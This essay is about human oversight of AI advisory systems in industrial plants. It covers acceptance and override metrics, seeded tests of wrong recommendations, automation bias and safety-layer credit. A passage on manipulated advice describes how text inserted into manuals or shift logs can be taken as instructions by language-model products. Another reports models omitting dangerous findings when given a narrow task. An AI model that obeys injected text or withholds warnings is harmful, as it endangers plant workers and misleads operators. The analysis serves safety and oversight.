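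The idea came from the operators' feedback. They said they had learned some better practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines, but that following its advice took too much effort and supervision. They wanted to know whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work.

The direct-control system runs every five minutes, so an operator entering new settings by hand at that rate would do it 288 times a day. The system collects readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and chooses the combination that uses the least energy within a set of safety limits. It discards any action in which it has low confidence. The data centre's local control system then checks the chosen actions against its own limits before carrying them out. Operators can take back control at any time, after which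 conventional rules run the cooling.

Google also restricted the software to a narrower range of operation, giving up some possible savings for safety. Cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline when direct control began and about 30% better nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the increase to additional data. They don't compare direct control with the advisory period, so the figures don't show how much Google gained by removing the manual step.

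Gamble and Gao do not give an acceptance rate either. The operators who complained about the effort may have been entering every recommendation, or they may have begun to skip some. Gamble and Gao also do not say whether the operators' vetting had ever stopped a bad recommendation, which is what another plant would most need to know before copying Google.

Operators who vet recommendations can also reject good ones. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, was amazed that the software learned to use winter conditions to make colder water than normal, which saved energy. An operator who received this as a recommendation might have rejected it because it looked odd.

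### Refineries, furnaces and power stations

*Closing the performance gap in day-to-day refinery operations*, an article by the vendor Imubit, describes how a refinery might use the advisory period before direct control. Shift supervisors accept or override the recommended setpoints and record why they override them. "Once crews trust the moves", the software can write setpoints itself, within limits the plant's engineers set. Imubit does not say how a plant should decide that crews trust the moves enough.

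Another vendor, iFactory, gives a typical acceptance rate of 40% in the seventh month of a project and 85% in the ninth, with closed-loop control starting in the tenth (*blast furnace ai optimization real time control for indian steel mills*). This is marketing material, so it is better evidence of how a vendor argues for closing the loop than of what operators do.

A blast furnace turns iron ore into molten iron, and operators keep the iron near a target temperature partly by adjusting how much powdered coal they inject. *An Operator Behavior Model for Thermal Control of Blast Furnace* (Hashimoto, Masuda and Yasuhara, 2022) describes a system that recommends every half-hour whether to raise, lower or hold the coal rate. The system combines a physical model of the furnace with a neural network trained to imitate skilled operators. During a 12-day trial at a working furnace, operators "mostly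 followed the guidance", but the paper gives no percentage.

Siemens VAI, which sold control software for blast furnaces, reported that advisory systems were very well accepted and made operation more uniform across shifts, but did not cut costs significantly. In *Expert Systems Controlling the Iron Making Process in Closed Loop Operation*, Klinger, Kronberger and colleagues argue that an operator following an advisory screen cannot keep up with many small corrections, some of which must be made at the same time. They say that only closed-loop systems have proven savings. Their main example is a South African furnace that used less fuel after it installed the company's software, but this compares operation with and without the software, so it doesn't show whether closed-loop operation saves more than advice does.

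Plants can also stop using advisory software altogether. EPRI's *Power Plant Optimization Industry Experience* (2005), a report from a research institute funded by the US power industry, estimated that utilities had installed optimisation software on 280 to 300 coal-fired units and were still using it on 100 to 130. All the units still using it ran it in closed loop. About 65 other units had used Ultramax, which was never set up for closed-loop operation, and none of them still used it.

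EPRI's figures don't prove that the advisory design was at fault, because Ultramax's maker had gone out of business. Utilities had also switched off closed-loop systems, for example after installing new pollution controls or when the engineer who championed the software moved to another plant. Some operators disliked the frequent changes or thought a smart operator could do as well. Still, a 2005 survey of acceptance rates could have covered only the systems still in use, so it would have missed the plants that had rejected the advice entirely.

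Electricity grids offer little evidence so far. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in grid control rooms as still at an early stage. One of the first such tools in use, GridOptions, gives operators several plans for relieving an overloaded line, so anyone measuring its acceptance rate would have to decide whether choosing any of the plans counts as acceptance.

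Britain's grid operator, NESO, publishes something like an override rate, though not for AI advice. Its "skip rate" measures how often the control room cannot use the cheapest way to balance supply and demand because of other operational factors. Dyke, who directs system operations at NESO, reports in *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* that the rate fell from 43% in January 2025 to 32% in December. Dyke stresses that some skips are unavoidable because engineers also have to keep the network secure.

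### Matching advice to action

To measure its own acceptance and override rates, a plant needs to store every recommendation with the time it was issued, the setpoint concerned, the current and recommended values, when it expires, and the software version that produced it. The plant also needs a record of every setpoint change, which many control systems already keep. An analyst can then look for a change that matches each recommendation.

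Matching an operator's action to a recommendation depends on a time limit and a tolerance. Hashimoto and colleagues counted advice as followed if operators acted within an hour, because operators normally adjusted the furnace about once an hour. But the system issued advice every half-hour, so one change in the coal rate could match two successive recommendations. The analyst should match the change to only one, usually the later, and mark the other as superseded.

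Each recommendation then goes into one of four categories:

- **Accepted.** The operator sets the recommended value within the time limit.
- **Modified.** She moves the setpoint in the recommended direction, but to a different value.
- **Rejected.** She refuses the recommendation explicitly or moves the setpoint the other way.
- **Ignored.** The advice expires without a response.

An accepted or modified change gets a second label, "later reversed", if the operator undoes it within a set period. This period should be longer for processes that respond more slowly. In a blast furnace, extra coal takes about three hours to affect the iron's temperature, so an operator may not see a reason to reverse the change until the next shift.

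Some matches are coincidences, because the operator would have made the same change without the advice. A plant can estimate how many by running the software in shadow mode, in which it stores its recommendations without displaying them. Hashimoto and colleagues made a similar comparison when they tested their neural network on past data. The network agreed with the operators at 71% of 720 points in time. Software that always recommended "hold" would have agreed more often, because the operators had left the coal rate alone at 77% of those points (counting changes that turned out badly as "hold"). When the network recommended a change, the operators had made the same change only 37% of the time.

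That 37% can serve as a baseline. Suppose operators at a similar furnace carry out 90% of recommended changes once they can see them. Without the advice, they would have done something else in 63% of cases, and now they do so in 10%. The advice has therefore changed what they do in 53 of every 63 cases where it could have, or 84%. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses this kind of calculation for experiments in which people did not give their own answer first. The calculation requires the two periods to be similar, so a plant should not compare a shadow month on one type of ore with an advisory month on another.

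Two further measurements, how long operators take to respond to the advice and what share of the relevant readings they open before accepting it, show how they reach their decisions. In Bahner and colleagues' AutoCAMS experiment, the share of readings opened predicted who would follow a false diagnosis. To measure this share, an engineer has to list the relevant readings for each type of recommendation beforehand. The measure works poorly where readings are always on display, because the software cannot record which ones the operator looks at. A quick response is hard to interpret by itself, since the operator may have already checked the furnace before the advice arrived. It is more useful to compare the response time with the same operator's usual pace, as with the time spent on each reading.

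### Several acceptance rates from one log

Suppose the furnace system from the earlier example issues 200 recommendations in a month. Operators accept 120, modify 18, reject 12 and ignore 50. They never open 30 of the 50 they ignore, and they later reverse 10 of the 120 they accept.

| What the plant counts | Calculation | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and not reversed, out of all issued | 110 / 200 | 55% |
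| Accepted, out of all issued | 120 / 200 | 60% |
| Accepted, out of those opened | 120 / 170 | 71% |
| Accepted, out of those answered | 120 / 150 | 80% |
| Accepted or modified, out of those answered | 138 / 150 | 92% |

A vendor could report 92% and a sceptical shift supervisor 55%, and both would be counting correctly. The rate rises further if the software also recommends "no change". Software that gives advice every half-hour for 30 days issues 1,440 recommendations, made up of the 200 above and 1,240 for "no change". If operators leave the setpoint alone each time it recommends "no change", the plant can report that they accepted 1,360 recommendations, or 94%.

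The acceptance rate can also depend on what the software does when an operator doesn't respond. In the Siemens system, a suggestion stays on the screen for a set period, typically between one and 30 minutes, and the operator can confirm or reject it. If she does neither, the software drops the suggestion in advisory mode but carries it out in closed-loop mode. If the furnace system had also carried out unanswered recommendations, it would have acted on the 50 that operators ignored. A plant that counted everything carried out as accepted would then have reported a rate of 85% instead of 60%, even though the operators had behaved the same way.

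An acceptance rate that counts every recommendation equally can hide operators' disagreement with the large ones. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026), which concerns software that recommends transfers of funds, instead measures the share of transferred money that followed accepted recommendations. This share averaged 74% after deployment, and the paper warns that it is not an acceptance rate by number of recommendations. A furnace operator might accept a hundred changes of half a degree and refuse one of ten degrees, which gives an acceptance rate of 99% by number but 83% by size.

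A rate can also reasonably leave out choices that operators never had. NESO's method for calculating skip rates excludes generating units that engineers could not have instructed because of limits on the network. NESO publishes two skip rates with different denominators, along with their definitions. A plant could be similarly transparent by reporting the counts in all the categories alongside any single rate.

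### Was the override right?

When an operator overrides a recommendation, someone has to check whether the operator prevented damage or rejected good advice. Hashimoto and colleagues judged operators' actions by their results so that their neural network would not imitate mistakes. They classed a cut in coal as wrong if the iron was more than 10°C below target ten hours later, and an increase as wrong if it was more than 10°C above. In one case, operators cut the coal although a temperature near the bottom of the furnace had been falling for five hours, and the iron ended up more than 50°C below target.

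This rule is simple enough to automate, but it scores actions by their results. A sensible cut in the coal rate would count as wrong if a bad batch of ore arrived six hours later and cooled the furnace. The rule also has no category for leaving the rate alone when it should have changed, so it does not capture the harm from an operator who ignores good advice. A reviewer can partly correct for hindsight by judging the decision on the readings the operator had at the time, before looking at the outcome.

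When an operator refuses advice, nobody sees what would have happened if she had accepted it. If she keeps the furnace at 360°C instead of raising it to 364°C, the plant's data will show the yield and tube temperatures only at 360°C. James, McDermott and colleagues (2008), in *Demonstration of Integrated Optimization Software at the Baldwin Energy Complex*, had the reverse problem at a coal-fired power station in Illinois, where they often could not tell what would have happened if staff had not taken the software's advice. They made their case with five examples instead. In one, an alert about a fan drawing more current than usual led engineers to a large hole in an air duct.

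The duct example is convincing because someone could inspect the duct. But the researchers worked for NeuCo, the software's vendor, and chose the five examples from a year of alerts, so the examples don't show how often the advice was useful. NeuCo could measure the benefits of the software's closed-loop functions by comparing periods when they were on with earlier periods when they were off. Those benefits are easier to measure than the benefits of advice, which may partly explain why Klinger and colleagues found proven savings only from closed-loop systems.

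Hashimoto and colleagues found that the typical error in the iron's temperature was 1.3°C smaller ten hours after operators followed the guidance than after they did not. In the same comparison for recommendations from the older physical model alone, the difference was only 0.1°C, which suggests that the neural network had improved the advice. But the operators chose which recommendations to follow. They may have departed from the guidance when the furnace was behaving unusually, and the error might then have been larger whatever they did.

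A simulator can estimate what would have happened if the operator had followed a rejected recommendation. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) describes one for treatment plants that forecasts 1,000 time steps in about 1.2 seconds, fast enough to run for every override. But if the simulator omits the same factors as the advisory software, its results will tend to favor the software's recommendation. For example, an operator who refused advice because she had seen unusually fine ore going into the furnace would look mistaken in a simulator with no data on the ore.

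Reviewers will be unable to decide some cases. Suppose they examine the 30 overrides in the invented log (18 modified and 12 rejected recommendations) and conclude that nine of the recommendations were wrong and six were right, but cannot decide about the other 15. The operators were then justified in between 30% and 80% of their overrides. If the plant dropped the undecided cases, it would report 60% with far too much confidence.

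To calculate the catch rate, the plant also needs to know how many wrong recommendations operators accepted. Reviewing all 120 would take a long time, so suppose it checks 40 at random and finds two wrong ones. At that rate, about six of the 120 would be wrong, and the catch rate would be 9 out of 15, or 60%. But with so small a sample, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from two to 17, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 82% down to 35%, even before allowing for the undecided overrides.

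### Running a seeded test

In a seeded test, plant staff write a recommendation they know is wrong and see whether operators catch it. An engineer who knows the unit might write "raise the outlet to 364°C" for a moment when one tube is already close to its temperature limit. Before the test, she records what would count as catching the error and which reading contradicts the advice, because without such a reading operators could catch the error only by luck.

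*ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating industrial AI advice, recommends judging a proposed action separately from the diagnosis behind it. Seeded tests can do the same by including some cases with a false diagnosis, as the AutoCAMS experiments did, and others with a correct diagnosis but a harmful action. Operators who are good at spotting one kind of error may miss the other.

A training simulator is the safest place for a test because a wrong setpoint cannot hurt anyone there, and the engineer can also simulate a faulty sensor. But people expect trouble in a simulator, so a test on the live advisory screen is closer to ordinary work. A live test requires a way to stop the operator from carrying out the bad advice.

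It is easy to keep a test recommendation from changing the process if the software writes the new value after the operator clicks "accept", because the plant can block the command. It is harder in a strictly advisory system, where the operator types the number into the control system. One solution is to have operators respond on the advisory screen before they make any change, and reveal the test as soon as they respond. The engineer should also choose a value that would do no harm if someone entered it. Locking the real setpoint would be a poor solution, since the operator might suddenly need to change it. A supervisor should know about the test and cancel it if a real disturbance begins.

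A perfect score on a small number of tests is weak evidence that operators catch nearly every wrong recommendation. If operators miss a share m of wrong recommendations, their chance of catching n in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 10%, they would still catch 30 out of 30 about 4% of the time. At 95% confidence, a perfect score on 30 tests shows only that the miss rate is below about 9.5%. *RecSys Factory* (2026), which describes software for managing online advertising, similarly calculates that the true success rate could be as low as 83.9% after 20 successes in 20 trials.

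| To show at 95% confidence that the miss rate is below | Tests needed with no misses | Tests needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

If the furnace system's 200 monthly recommendations included two tests, the plant would need 15 months to run 30 tests and more than 12 years to run 299. It could finish sooner by combining results from several crews or using a simulator, but combined results can hide large differences between people. For example, if five operators each take six tests, and four of them catch all six while the fifth misses three, the overall catch rate is still 90%.

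The plant should report the catch rate, meaning the share of wrong recommendations that operators stopped, together with the share of sound recommendations that the same operators refused over the same period. For example, it might report that operators stopped 24 of 30 wrong recommendations and refused 5% of the sound ones.

### Operators who recognise the tests

Operators talk at shift handover, so a test that surprises the first crew may not surprise the third. They may also notice that tests arrive only on quiet weekday afternoons, or that the wrong numbers are always round. The catch rate then rises because operators have learned to recognise the tests, while genuine errors get through as often as before.

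The plant can make the tests harder to recognise by choosing times at random and basing them on real mistakes the software has made. It can also check whether operators who pass the tests catch genuine errors that reviewers find later. If operators catch more seeded errors but open no more readings before accepting ordinary advice, they may be recognising the tests. The plant can ask them which reading contradicted the advice, since someone who only recognised the test may not know.

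Frequent tests also change the behavior they measure. If one recommendation in ten is a test, operators have good reason to check all of them, and they will probably catch a larger share of errors than they would if the software were wrong once in a thousand times. Anthropic's study of coding agents avoided this by planting a single dangerous command in each session. An operator may also mistake a strange but correct and urgent recommendation for a test and refuse it, or dismiss a real software fault as another test and not report it.

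### When acceptance becomes a target

A manager who has paid for the software may set an acceptance target as an easy way to encourage its use. Operators can meet the target by using the advice well, but they can also accept a change and reverse it half an hour later or, near the end of the month, approve advice they doubt. The acceptance rate then measures compliance with the target as well as agreement with the software.

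The screen design can also pressure operators to accept recommendations, even without a target. In the Siemens system, an operator who rejects certain suggestions has to type a reason, which engineers use to tune the software. If confirming takes only one click, a tired operator has an incentive to confirm. A plant could reduce the extra effort of rejecting by offering a short list of common reasons, with a text box for anything unusual.

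NESO has set targets for its skip rate, according to Modo Energy's *NESO Dispatch Transparency Event* (2026), but Dyke insists that meeting a metric was never the purpose of the work. NESO's staff investigated why skips happened and found many causes, some of which better data and systems could fix. Dyke now wants to focus on preventable skips. Plant managers who took this approach to overrides would set a target for investigating them, and would welcome finding that some had prevented damage.

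### From high acceptance to a closed loop

If a plant closes the loop and lets the software act without operator approval, the software will also carry out the recommendations that operators would have refused. The review of overrides therefore matters much more to this decision than the acceptance rate, although a high rate is often used to argue that the plant would lose almost nothing by closing the loop. If operators accept 98% of recommendations, but even a few of the 2% they refused would have burst a furnace tube, the record is an argument against direct control.

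Accepted recommendations need checking too, because operators may have done useful work that the log does not show. They might have waited for a maintenance crew to leave before raising the temperature, or made a large change in several steps. Software with write access would need to get the information behind those decisions some other way, or have limits that make it unnecessary.

A long run without harm is also weaker evidence than it looks. If 2,000 accepted recommendations have caused no damage, the true rate of damaging ones could still be about 0.15%, by the same arithmetic as for the seeded tests. That would mean one damaging recommendation about every three months at 200 recommendations a month, or about every two days at Google's pace of one set of actions every five minutes. This comparison is rough, because frequent small changes may each carry less risk than occasional large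 ones. But the advisory record may no longer apply if a plant speeds up the software when it closes the loop.

The record also applies only to the model and conditions that produced it. EPRI found that changes in equipment or coal could force a utility to recalibrate its optimisation software. The wastewater simulator's developers suggest retraining it after seasonal changes, maintenance or major changes to the plant, which takes only 6.5 minutes. A year of accepted recommendations may therefore come from several versions of the software, and the version given control may have almost no record of its own. Before giving a new version write access, the plant could run it on past data, including every case in which operators rightly refused the old version's advice.

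An advisory period also provides little evidence about what happens when the software fails while it is in control. If an advisory system loses its connection to the sensors, the recommendations stop and the operator keeps running the plant, but a closed-loop system has to hand over control safely in the middle of an action. Google built automatic fallback and smooth transfers into its system for this purpose. A plant has to test such mechanisms directly, for example by cutting the connection during a supervised trial.

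A plant can automate its control loops in stages. The Siemens system has a separate setting for each type of corrective action, so a steelworks could let the software adjust the coal rate but only recommend changes to the ore mixture. Blast furnace automation seems to have developed in roughly this way. *Automatic Control of Hot Metal Temperature* describes a system that adjusted the coal rate automatically in a working plant. But Hashimoto, Masuda and colleagues (2026) report in *A Human–Machine Interface for Efficient and Stable Blast Furnace Operation* that nobody has fully automated a blast furnace, and they favour further automation that keeps operators involved in the main decisions. They note that if the iron cools and solidifies inside the furnace, recovery takes more than a month.

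## What an advisory boundary still prevents when almost everything is accepted

A plant can also move away from the closed loop by strengthening the human check. For example, three identical furnaces could have the same AI system and automatic shutdown but apply changes differently. In the first, the software has write access and changes the outlet temperature itself. In the second, an operator enters nearly all the changes the AI system recommends. In the third, the operator enters a change only after checking it against information the AI system does not use, such as the reading from a separate thermometer on the hottest tube and a written limit for that tube.

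| Failure | AI has write access | Operator accepts nearly everything | Operator checks independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible but wrong setpoint (364°C when one tube is near its limit) | Takes effect at once | Usually takes effect, slightly later | She refuses it if the separate thermometer shows the hot tube |
| Absurd command (640°C) | Takes effect unless a limit blocks it | She probably refuses it | She almost certainly refuses it |
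| Rapid series (20 changes in ten minutes) | All 20 take effect | Only the few she has time to enter take effect | Fewer still take effect |
| Intruder controls the AI system | Intruder can send any command the software can send | Intruder can only display bad advice, but plausible advice usually passes | Bad advice passes if the check is also compromised or does not cover the danger |

### Pace, authority and gross errors

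The second operator protects the furnace from a rapid series of changes even if she never questions one. Suppose a software fault adds two degrees to the setpoint every 30 seconds. Software with write access would raise it by 40 degrees in ten minutes, perhaps before the first change has had its full effect on the tubes. An operator who enters a new value every five minutes would raise it by four degrees in that time, and by then she may see the temperatures climbing. But her pace doesn't prevent slow drift, because if the advice is one degree too high every day for a month, she has time to enter all 30 changes.

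An operator who believes wrong advice needs new information to change her mind, so she needs time to notice the advice's effects. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, discuss a nuclear reactor that lost about 2,000 gallons of cooling water while it was shut down. The operators recognised the leak and stopped it within 17 minutes. Risk analysts asked what would have happened if the operators had not believed that the water level was falling. Whaley and Kelly argue that the pumps would soon have begun to fail audibly and set off alarms, which would have forced the operators to think again while they still had time to add water. A furnace operator gets a similar second chance only if the damage shows up on an instrument before it becomes irreversible.

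The operator's authority also limits what advisory software can change. If her account cannot change the shutdown system's trip temperature, no recommendation she accepts can change it. However, this limit can be looser than the one on software with write access. A plant could allow software with write access to change only one setpoint, between 355°C and 365°C, while advisory software can recommend anything the operator can do, including silencing an alarm or switching a pump to manual.

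Some protections apply whoever gives the command. According to *Control systems*, guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, control and protection systems can prevent both automatic and manual actions that might start a hazard. An interlock that keeps the fuel valve shut when there is no air flow works the same way in all three furnaces.

People are also more likely to notice a large error than a small one. In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) give the example of a technician who sets up his test equipment wrongly and then finds that three instruments in a row seem to need adjusting. They estimate a 10% chance that he adjusts all three without becoming suspicious if the apparent error is small, and a 0.1% chance if it is large. These figures are their judgements rather than measurements, but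 the direction is believable. An operator who has run a furnace at about 360°C for years would surely hesitate to set it to 640°C.

Even so, a plant shouldn't count on that refusal. In Anthropic's study, 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command. A limit in the controller that rejects any setpoint above 370°C would block 640°C every time, and a second limit on how fast the setpoint can change would stop the rapid series. With both limits in place, the first furnace would be about as safe as the second against these two failures. The operator's advantage would then be in catching absurd recommendations that nobody had written a limit for, such as a normally reasonable temperature sent to a furnace that is about to shut down.

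### No command path for an intruder

An advisory boundary limits what an intruder can do, no matter how often the operator rejects the AI's advice. If the AI system controls a furnace directly, an intruder who takes it over can send commands at any hour, as fast as the network allows. If the system only advises, the intruder can only change what the operator reads. To do damage, the intruder has to know enough about the furnace to write advice that looks sensible, and then wait for someone to follow it.

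This protection depends on the advisory computer having no way to write to the controllers. If it can reach them over the network, or stores a password that would let it write to them, an intruder may be able to use that route even though the product never does. Equipment that physically allows data to pass only from the plant to the AI system is a much stronger safeguard than an "advisory mode" setting.

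A confirm button is weaker for the same reason. Software that acts on a click already has write access, so an intruder who controls it may not need the click. In the AutoCAMS simulation, people caught accidental errors about as often with a confirm button as with manual entry, but the two designs can differ greatly in how well they withstand an attack.

### Manipulated advice

An intruder can influence the AI system's advice by falsifying sensor readings, without taking over the system itself. If the outlet sensor reads 350°C when the true temperature is 360°C, an AI system that is working correctly will recommend more heat. The operator also sees 350°C on her screen, so the recommendation looks right to her. A drifting sensor would produce the same result without an intruder.

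Swain and Guttmann use tax returns to explain this kind of failure. A firm that prepares a customer's return depends completely on the records he brings in. If those records are wrong but believable, the return will be wrong even if the firm's arithmetic is flawless, whether the customer made a mistake or invented the figures.

Products that use language models add another route, because they also read text such as manuals, maintenance notes and shift logs. Someone who can edit one of those documents might insert wording that the model treats as an instruction or as a fact about the plant. The operator would see only the recommendation, perhaps with a reference to a document she trusts. To detect the problem, she would need to compare the recommendation with the original manual or with the furnace itself, since reading it more carefully would not help much.

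The operator can use the third furnace's separate thermometer to catch both kinds of manipulation, as long as an intruder who can alter the AI system's data cannot also alter the thermometer's. If both sets of readings pass through the same computer, an intruder who controls that computer could falsify both, so the operator could not rely on one to check the other.

### Why a second look may not be a second opinion

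The most obvious reason an operator's check may fail together with the AI system is that both rely on the same sensors. Whaley and Kelly quote the reliability specialist Spurgin, who argues that actions based on the same diagnosis of the same plant indications are closely connected, so one wrong diagnosis is likely to make them all wrong.

The advice can also change what the operator looks for. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) examines software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. The software helped some readers with some cases but led others to make more errors. Alberdi and colleagues suggest several reasons besides complacency. A reader may search the rest of the image less thoroughly because false marks have used up her time. She may also require stronger evidence before acting on an unmarked area, and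 so not order further tests in a borderline case where she once would have. These effects could appear even in readers who said they distrusted the software. In a control room, an assistant that identifies the feed pump as the cause of a fault may lead the operator to check the pump's trends but not the heat exchanger's.

An AI system given a narrow task can leave out dangers it would otherwise report. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave four language models 64 written radiology cases that each contained a lung nodule and a separate, dangerous finding. When asked for all significant findings, the models reported the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they reported it in only 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. One flagship model in the wider study reliably reported the danger even when given a narrow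 task. But a furnace system whose task is to improve yield might leave out a warning it could have given, and an operator who expects it to mention anything important might not check for herself.

In a smaller test of 24 cases, Shin had a separate AI critic review each case with an open-ended question, and the critic restored every omitted finding. A plant could copy this cheaply, but the critic would not help against a false temperature reading if it used the same data.

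Swain and Guttmann describe a similar problem between people. A checker who believes a colleague's work is reliable expects it to be right and may miss a plainly visible error. They estimate that checkers miss 1% of errors when taking their own measurement, 10% in ordinary checking with a written procedure, and 50% when reading out the instructions while a colleague carries them out. They based these estimates partly on studies of factory inspectors, who found between 30% and 90% of defects and did worse when defects were rare.

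### Putting a number on dependence

The handbook (NUREG/CR-1278) includes formulas for how much one failure raises the chance of the next. Let N be the probability that a person fails at a task when nothing that came before affects it. If the preceding task has failed, the probability rises by an amount that depends on how closely the two tasks are linked. The last column below applies the formulas to a furnace operator who receives 20 wrong recommendations and would miss 1% of errors if she judged independently.

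| Dependence | Probability of failure | With N = 0.01 | Wrong recommendations she accepts, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.06 | 1.2 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.15 | 3.0 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.51 | 10.1 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 20 |

Each formula is a weighted average of N and certain failure, a + (1 − a)N, where a, the weight on certain failure, is one-twentieth for low dependence, one-seventh for moderate and one-half for high. The probability of failure therefore never falls below a, however skilled the person is. At high dependence, halving N from 1% to 0.5% lowers the chance of accepting a wrong recommendation only from 50.5% to about 50.3%. Training the operator to judge the furnace better on her own would help very little if she continued to judge it through the AI system's advice.

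Swain and Guttmann designed the formulas to estimate how human error affects safety equipment in nuclear plants. They were thinking mainly of one person doing successive tasks, such as reopening several valves after maintenance, although they also applied the levels to checkers. They used judgement to choose weights that gave believable answers, and called these weights interim values. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that analysts have used the weights unchanged for more than four decades.

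Yang and Park have begun to estimate a from experiments, using records of students who raised the power of a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, a ranged from about 20% to 100%, always above the handbook's moderate level. But each estimate is based on only one or two runs in which both actions failed, so one more mistake could change it greatly. They also found less dependence between actions on different parts of the screen. If that preliminary result holds up, it would be a small argument for displaying the evidence away from the advice.

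Applying the formulas to AI advice stretches them further, because the first "failure" is a computer's recommendation rather than a person's mistake. Whaley and Kelly warn that the handbook's method deals with small steps such as pressing buttons and turning switches. For larger decisions, they advise assuming independence unless the analyst can name a psychological reason for a link. Two good candidates here are the shared readings and the influence of the advice on her search.

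The experiments with false diagnoses allow a rough comparison. In the first experiment that Manzey and colleagues reported in 2012, 7.1% of students without an aid misdiagnosed the final fault, compared with 42.9% of those whose aid showed a false diagnosis. Solving for *a* gives 38%, which is between moderate and high dependence. The 7.1% is one student out of 14, so the estimate mainly shows that assuming low dependence would be optimistic.

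### What credit an approval deserves

Before a plant relies on the operator's approval, its engineers have to decide how much risk reduction to attribute to it in a hazard analysis. Many use layer of protection analysis, in which they estimate how often a dangerous event would begin and multiply that by the probability that each independent safeguard fails to stop it.

Suppose the AI system recommends a dangerous setpoint once every ten years, and the automatic shutdown fails one time in 100. If engineers assume that the operator stops none of these recommendations, they would expect an accident once in 1,000 years. If they assume that she stops nine in ten, they would expect one in 10,000 years. If she actually stops one in four, an accident would happen about once in 1,300 years, which is 7.5 times as often as the engineers calculated when they assumed nine in ten.

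The assumption of nine in ten has a reputable source. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats an operator's response to an alarm as a low-integrity safety function if it reduces risk by up to a factor of ten. If a larger reduction is claimed, the whole arrangement, including the operator, becomes a safety instrumented system and has to meet a stricter standard. According to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), some companies give alarms no credit for reducing risk, while others allow a factor of 100. In *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, Logerot questions whether plants do enough to ensure even the 90% success rate they commonly claim.

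Approving advice is a different task from answering an alarm. An alarm signals that something is wrong and usually has a prepared response, while a recommendation proposes an improvement, and the easiest response is to accept it. An operator who accepts a dangerous setpoint starts an accident rather than failing to stop one that was already developing. HSE's guidance on alarms expressly excludes tasks in which the operator's failure would be the initiating event, and *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, a trade article, also distinguishes operator actions that begin a hazard from interventions that correct one.

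According to *Using Alarms As a Layer of Protection* (2012), a valid protection layer must be specific, auditable, independent and dependable. Routine approval is weak on all four. It isn't aimed at any particular hazard, the log records that the operator accepted a recommendation but not whether she checked it, she uses the AI system's sensors, and few plants have measured how often she catches bad recommendations.

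An approval can also be given without an independent check. Swain and Guttmann describe a factory whose procedures required an inspector to look up the correct torque for a bolt and then watch the assembler apply it. In practice, the inspector asked the assembler what the torque should be, then watched him tighten the bolt while the assembler looked at the inspector instead of the meter. An analyst who assumed the inspector caught 90% of errors would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of ten.

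The safest starting point is therefore to give routine approval no credit as a protection layer, and to treat accepted wrong advice as a possible cause of an accident. A plant could earn credit for a more specific check, such as requiring the operator to read the separate tube thermometer before any increase and refuse the increase if the reading exceeds a stated limit. To support a tenfold risk reduction at 95% confidence, she and her colleagues would have to pass 29 seeded tests of that hazard without a miss. The thermometer would also have to be separate from the automatic shutdown's sensor, or one faulty instrument could defeat both layers.

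### The case for keeping a weak check

Supporters of the advisory boundary can argue that an operator who stops one dangerous recommendation in four still prevents a quarter of the accidents. Swain and Guttmann argue similarly against the view that workers become careless once they know somebody will check their work. They reason that a checker who catches half the errors does harm only if the worker's error rate more than doubles, and they knew of no such case in the work they studied.

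That margin shrinks as the operator catches fewer errors. If she catches a quarter of them, a one-third increase in wrong recommendations cancels the benefit of her review. At the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught, a 16% increase is enough. The AI system's owner might test it less thoroughly or install an update sooner because an operator must approve every recommendation, even though her review will not itself make the system less accurate.

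The more serious danger is that the operator's approval replaces a more effective safeguard. Suppose an operator would stop 25 of 100 dangerous recommendations and an automatic limit would stop 90. With the limit alone, ten get through. Adding the operator's check reduces that to seven or eight, if the two fail independently. But if the plant decides that the operator's approval makes the limit unnecessary, 75 get through.

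How often plants make that trade is unknown, but an advisory system does not force them to make it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) concludes from cases in driving, aviation and air defence that a human in the loop cannot prevent every error, and recommends combining human and technical safeguards. For a furnace, this could mean choosing the setpoint limits, interlocks and shutdown as if the software had write access, while also keeping the operator.

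Automatic limits can't cover everything an operator might know, such as that a maintenance crew is working near the burners. If the AI system has no record of the crew and the recommended temperature is within its normal range, every automatic safeguard will let the change through, and the operator's refusal may be all that protects the crew. During such work, the plant could let the crew's supervisor lock the setpoint, so that the crew's safety doesn't depend on whether the operator stops to think before accepting.

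## What makes operators catch more wrong advice

A useful measure has to help operators tell wrong advice from right, so that they catch more of the wrong advice without refusing much more of the sound advice. Telling them to refuse every second recommendation could raise the catch rate to 50%, but they would then refuse half of the sound advice too. None of the relevant experiments used plant operators. Those on training used students, and most of the others recruited members of the public online.

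### Training with false diagnoses

A trainer can set up a simulator so that its diagnostic aid is occasionally wrong. Trainees who discover the errors learn to check even an aid that is nearly always right. In one AutoCAMS experiment with 24 participants, those who had experienced such failures in training later checked the aid's diagnoses significantly more thoroughly. But more checking doesn't guarantee that operators will catch more errors, since some AutoCAMS students opened every necessary reading and still followed a false diagnosis.

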